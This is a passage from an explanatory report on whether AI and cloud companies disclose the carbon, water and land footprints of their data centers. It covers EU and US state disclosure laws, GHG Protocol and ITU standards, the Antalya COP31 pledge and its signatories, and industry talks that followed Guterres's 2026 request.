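The directive also applies to foreign groups with more than €450 million in EU revenue and a large enough subsidiary or branch there. Their first reports are due in 2029 and will cover 2028. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would pass the revenue threshold if just 1% of its revenue came from the EU. European law could therefore eventually require some of the Scope 3 information that the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring. The Commission has postponed the detailed standards for foreign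 groups, so how much they will have to disclose isn't settled.

Google and Microsoft were publishing their emissions before the EU's disclosure directive existed, so Marketplace probably gives the directive too much credit for the carbon figures they publish. The directive may do more to change what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

### American laws on water and power

Mary Nichols, the former chair of CARB, told Marketplace that people are beginning to realize how little they know about data centers, including how much of the grid's capacity the centers use. SB 253 requires companies to report their total emissions, not the electricity used at each site, so its disclosures won't show this. Some states have passed laws that deal more directly with data centers, but the information companies report under those laws goes mostly to utilities and permit offices.

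Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, applies to large new electricity users, generally those needing at least 75 megawatts. Data centers are the main example. These users must tell the utility whether they have made a similar request for power elsewhere in Texas, which helps grid planners avoid counting the same project twice. They must also say whether they have backup generators. These disclosures don't give residents a yearly figure for electricity or water use.

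Minnesota also passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of data centers with very large water needs to consult the state's water regulator before applying for a permit. This is closer to what the data center neighbors Guterres mentioned need, because the consultation happens before construction. But the law covers only planned water use in one state, and it doesn't provide a footprint figure for any company or AI model.

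In 2025, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 93, which would have required data-center owners to give their water supplier an estimate of expected water use before applying for a business license, and to report actual use when renewing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

No US federal law appears to require data centers to publish their yearly water or electricity use. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, proposed in 2024, would have created a voluntary system for reporting AI's environmental effects, but Congress did not pass it.

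### Standards that could make the figures comparable

A disclosure law works much better if companies calculate their figures the same way. ITU's 2026 guidelines for AI systems (ITU-T L.1801) offer a common life-cycle approach, which could make figures for AI models easier to compare, but only if companies also make the same choices within it. A shared method would have to settle differences like those between how Google and Mistral calculated their chatbot figures, or at least require companies to state their choices.

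ITU's recommendations are voluntary unless a government makes them part of its law. The AI Act and SB 253 don't require companies to use L.1801, and the COP31 pledge that mentions the guidelines is voluntary too.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has more immediate legal force, because SB 253 requires companies to follow it. The Protocol's managers are revising its Scope 2 rules. Their proposal, released for public comment in October 2025, would let a company count clean power in its market-based figure only if the power was generated in the same hour the company used it, on a grid that could deliver it. Smaller companies could be exempt, and some existing contracts might stay under the current rules. The managers planned to finish the revision in 2027, and companies would start applying it later.

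Under this change, the imaginary data center that buys solar power but runs on gas at night would report about 2,400 tons of market-based emissions instead of zero. A company could also no longer use surplus wind power in Texas to cancel out emissions from a data center in Virginia, which is on a separate grid.

The proposal would also require companies to stop using the ordinary grid average for power they haven't matched. They would instead use an average that excludes clean power already claimed by others or, where no such average exists, a rate for fossil fuels alone. This would reduce the double counting that Ernst & Young described outside Europe, but it could overstate emissions on grids with plenty of unclaimed clean power.

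SB 253, as enacted, doesn't let the California Air Resources Board (CARB) replace the Greenhouse Gas Protocol with another standard before 2033. If the Protocol adopts a stricter Scope 2 method, that method could therefore become part of California's reports without a new vote by the legislature, although CARB's rules for 2027 and later may affect how soon.

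## How have companies responded to Guterres?

AI companies have no legal obligation to answer Guterres, and none appears to have done so publicly. As of early December 2026, there were no known reports of a company joining the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, promising everything he asked for, or explaining why it wouldn't.

Articles from the day of the speech, including *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy, says UN chief* (St. John, 2026) and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026), quote no company. That alone means little, because reporters were writing within hours of the speech. Companies' apparent silence over the next five months means more. The UN had published no template or deadline, so companies had nothing to sign, but any of them could have announced its support in its own words.

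In July, Guterres again called on technology companies to disclose the "full footprint" of their data centers, again including carbon, water and land, according to Axios. In June he had asked about the impact of a company's "systems". If he meant data centers then too, a cloud company could comply without reporting AI separately. But Axios paraphrased most of what he said, so the change in wording may not be deliberate.

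The closest a company has come to endorsing Guterres's request is a remark by Kara Hurst, Amazon's sustainability chief, who told Axios that all companies building data centers should disclose their footprints, preferably under a single standard. She was not replying to Guterres. Axios published the remark in July but notes that she gave the interview before "the UN announcement", which could mean either the June speech or the July repeat. Amazon still does not disclose its total electricity use.

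Axios found that top executives at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta generally say they support transparency, but the companies' reports vary widely. These four have about two-thirds of the data-center power capacity in a ranking of 15 companies by the financial firm Jefferies, so an agreement among them would cover much of the industry.

The environmental figures that companies have released since June are weak evidence of a response to Guterres, because companies publish such figures every year. Meta released its 2025 data in November, for example, but Axios was already expecting a Meta report in July.

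Boris Gamazaychikov, whose firm advises companies on AI's environmental effects, expects pressure on AI companies to come from customers such as consumer brands. He told Axios in July that he didn't think "anything regulatory" would happen soon. California's first emissions reports were due four months later, so he was too pessimistic about that law. He may still be right about AI, because those reports don't separate its emissions from those of a company's other work.

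### What the Antalya pledge asks for

Companies can sign the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge. Turkey, which held the presidency of COP31, released the text on October 27, 2026, and launched the pledge with the ITU on November 16. The pledge covers four areas: powering and building data centers sustainably, designing and buying AI responsibly, assessing and reporting its effects, and helping developing countries use AI against climate change.

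| | Guterres's request, June 2026 | Antalya pledge, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Every major AI company | Any government, company or other organization that signs |
| Disclosure | Each company publishes its carbon, water and land footprints | Signatories support assessment and reporting in general |
| Method | None given | International standards, with ITU's guidelines as an example |
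| Power | Renewable, at every data center | A larger share from "zero- and low-emission energy" |
| Deadline | 2030 for power, none for disclosure | None in the main text |
| Legal force | None | None |

The largest difference is in disclosure. Under the COP31 text, a signatory could support reporting by, for example, promoting international cooperation that builds the capacity to assess AI's effects, or helping to share results and data as national circumstances and laws allow. A company could do the first by paying for training courses on ITU's method, without publishing its own figures. The preamble notes AI's growing demand for electricity, water, land and critical materials, but none of the four actions includes publishing a footprint for any of them.

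The pledge is broader than Guterres's request in some respects. It includes reusing and recycling hardware and sharing the cost of new power lines appropriately, neither of which Guterres mentioned in his sentence about AI companies. It also points to a method, which is an improvement.

The pledge's wording on power allows for nuclear plants. Renewables supply about 27% of the electricity that data centers use worldwide and nuclear about 15%, according to International Energy Agency figures that St. John quotes. So about 27% of the supply fits Guterres's wording, and at least 42% fits the pledge's. The main text doesn't define "low-emission", and a gas plant that captures most of its carbon might qualify. It also sets no target for the clean share, so a company that raised its share from 42% to 43% would have done what the pledge suggests.

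Turkey's plans fit comfortably within the pledge but set a lower target for clean power than Guterres requested. Its industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said the country aims to have at least 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity by 2030 and to buy at least 60% of the electricity from low-carbon sources under long-term contracts, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). Guterres's request would require the companies running those data centers to use 100% renewable power by the same year.

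#### Optional commitments

Signatories can choose further commitments from an annex for their type of organization. The wording of the governments' annex is much closer to what Guterres wanted. A government can pledge to "progressively request" that providers of AI systems disclose energy and environmental data, using international standards. It can also pledge to start a public national inventory of the energy use and emissions of information technology, and aim to include AI eventually.

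Companies could be more likely to act on a request from a government than on one from Guterres, because governments buy AI services and can require disclosure in their contracts. But the annex doesn't state whether providers should give the data to the public or only to officials. Its wording on energy is firmer, since governments can pledge to "progressively require" zero- and low-emission energy for AI infrastructure. That pledge is optional, though, and a government can choose a training program instead.

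Sustainability Online's *Framework launched at COP31 to 'make AI part of the climate solution'* (2026) reports that the pledge encourages signatories to commit to energy and environmental disclosure. But signatories choose their own commitments, so a company could presumably sign without committing to disclosure.

#### Accountability

ITU (2026) announced that signatories of the Antalya AI Pledge commit to "measurable actions" and that yearly tracking through 2030 will ensure accountability. When the pledge's text came out, Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute had welcomed its direction but said it "lacks the accountability mechanisms" to steer countries and companies onto a better path (World Resources Institute, *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability*, 2026).

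The text supports Tachovsky. Its objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive", and it includes no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. It invites signatories to take stock of their "collective progress" at each yearly climate conference until 2030, starting with COP32 in late 2027. Such a review could report that the group had improved without showing what any one company had done.

Tachovsky wants mandatory disclosure of AI companies' energy and water use. He also objected that the pledge includes no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centers that affect them. Guterres was also thinking of these communities when he made his request in June.

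### Who signed the pledge, and who didn't

Alibaba was the only big technology company among the pledge's 90 endorsers at its launch, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*. Nine endorsers were governments: South Korea, which uses a lot of AI, and eight small countries. Other private companies, think tanks and nongovernmental organizations made up much of the rest.

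Kacır gave a slightly lower count of 80 endorsements as of that morning, probably because some signatures came later. Those endorsements included 271 specific commitments, an average of a little over three per signatory, but the total doesn't show how many concern disclosure or how many came from companies.

Signing the pledge may change little for Alibaba, because the company already published yearly reports and had a clean-energy goal. Reporting a separate footprint for its Qwen models would be new, but the pledge's main text doesn't include that commitment.

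Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for comment. Amazon declined to discuss the pledge but pointed to its new target for the carbon intensity of its electricity and repeated its commitment to net-zero emissions by 2040. Neither target meets Guterres's request for published footprints.

The pledge creates no obligations and allows nuclear power, so signing would have required little of these companies. None of them has explained why it didn't sign, but American politics may be part of the reason. The United States stayed away from the UN climate talks for a second year after President Trump withdrew from the process, and Trump supports both rapid AI expansion and continued use of fossil fuels. A company that depends on federal goodwill might see more risk than benefit in signing a UN-backed climate promise. It might also worry that shareholders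 would hold it to even a voluntary promise. Some Amazon shareholders are already concerned about the environmental impact of its data centers and the opposition to them.

The pledge is open for signature until COP32, and ITU has said it is in contact with major technology companies. In early December, ITU was still inviting endorsements on its *Green Digital Action* page. The page doesn't list signatories, and no other large AI company is known to have signed since. ITU also uses the page to promote an appeal for universities and colleges to sign, so the number of signatories could grow considerably without another AI company joining.

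### Private talks in the United States

American technology companies have been more willing to discuss disclosure in private. *Big tech, green groups in talks over data centre guardrails* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and Anthropic as members of the Responsible Data Center Collaborative. The group's environmental members include the Natural Resources Defense Council, the World Wildlife Fund and the Sierra Club. The Rockefeller Foundation, a large funder of climate work, supports the talks, which began in September 2026 and are due to run through February 2027.

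The members are trying to agree on guidelines for American data centers, and their agenda includes energy, water, community engagement, and transparency and accountability. The group's charter calls for a "national compact" under which projects would benefit local economies, create good jobs and run on "affordable and reliable clean energy", according to *Climate funders convened a data center forum. They triggered a reckoning* (2026), a Politico article reposted by the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition. Like the Antalya pledge, that wording does not exclude nuclear power.

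The talks had produced no reported agreement on disclosure by mid-November. Participants can use what they learn but can't reveal who said it. This may help competitors speak frankly about which figures they could publish, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out which companies favor or resist disclosure.

The Chamber of Commerce is also taking part, although it led the business groups that challenged California's emissions law in court. The two positions are compatible if it wants disclosure to stay voluntary. But a compact it could accept might then lack the most helpful feature, a rule requiring all companies to publish at once.

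By November 15, the talks were close to collapse. More than 100 environmental and progressive groups had objected to them, NRDC had threatened to quit, and organizers had canceled a meeting planned for that week. Rania Masri of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network said she had begun organizing to "dismantle this whole forum" as soon as she was invited.

Opponents of data centers have some reason to think they can do better outside the talks. In the midterm elections on November 3, voters in dozens of American cities approved restrictions or bans on data centers, and a group that believes it can stop a project has less to gain from bargaining over what the owner will publish. But the votes also give companies a stronger motive to disclose than Guterres's speech did, because a town that distrusts a company can refuse to host its data center. At COP31, the UN climate chief, Simon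 Stiell, warned that AI companies' "licence to operate" was already "on thin ice" in many countries.

### After Guterres leaves office

Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, and there is no known UN plan to continue the initiative after that. The next Secretary-General could adopt it, change it or let it lapse. There is also no known group of participating companies that could keep it going.

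The Antalya pledge is more likely to last, because ITU supports it and its schedule of reviews runs to 2030. Tachovsky sees the first review, at COP32, as a chance to move toward "real accountability". The new Secretary-General could use that review to ask signatories for their carbon, water and land footprints. That would revive the main part of Guterres's request, but Alibaba would be the only big technology company asked unless others sign first.
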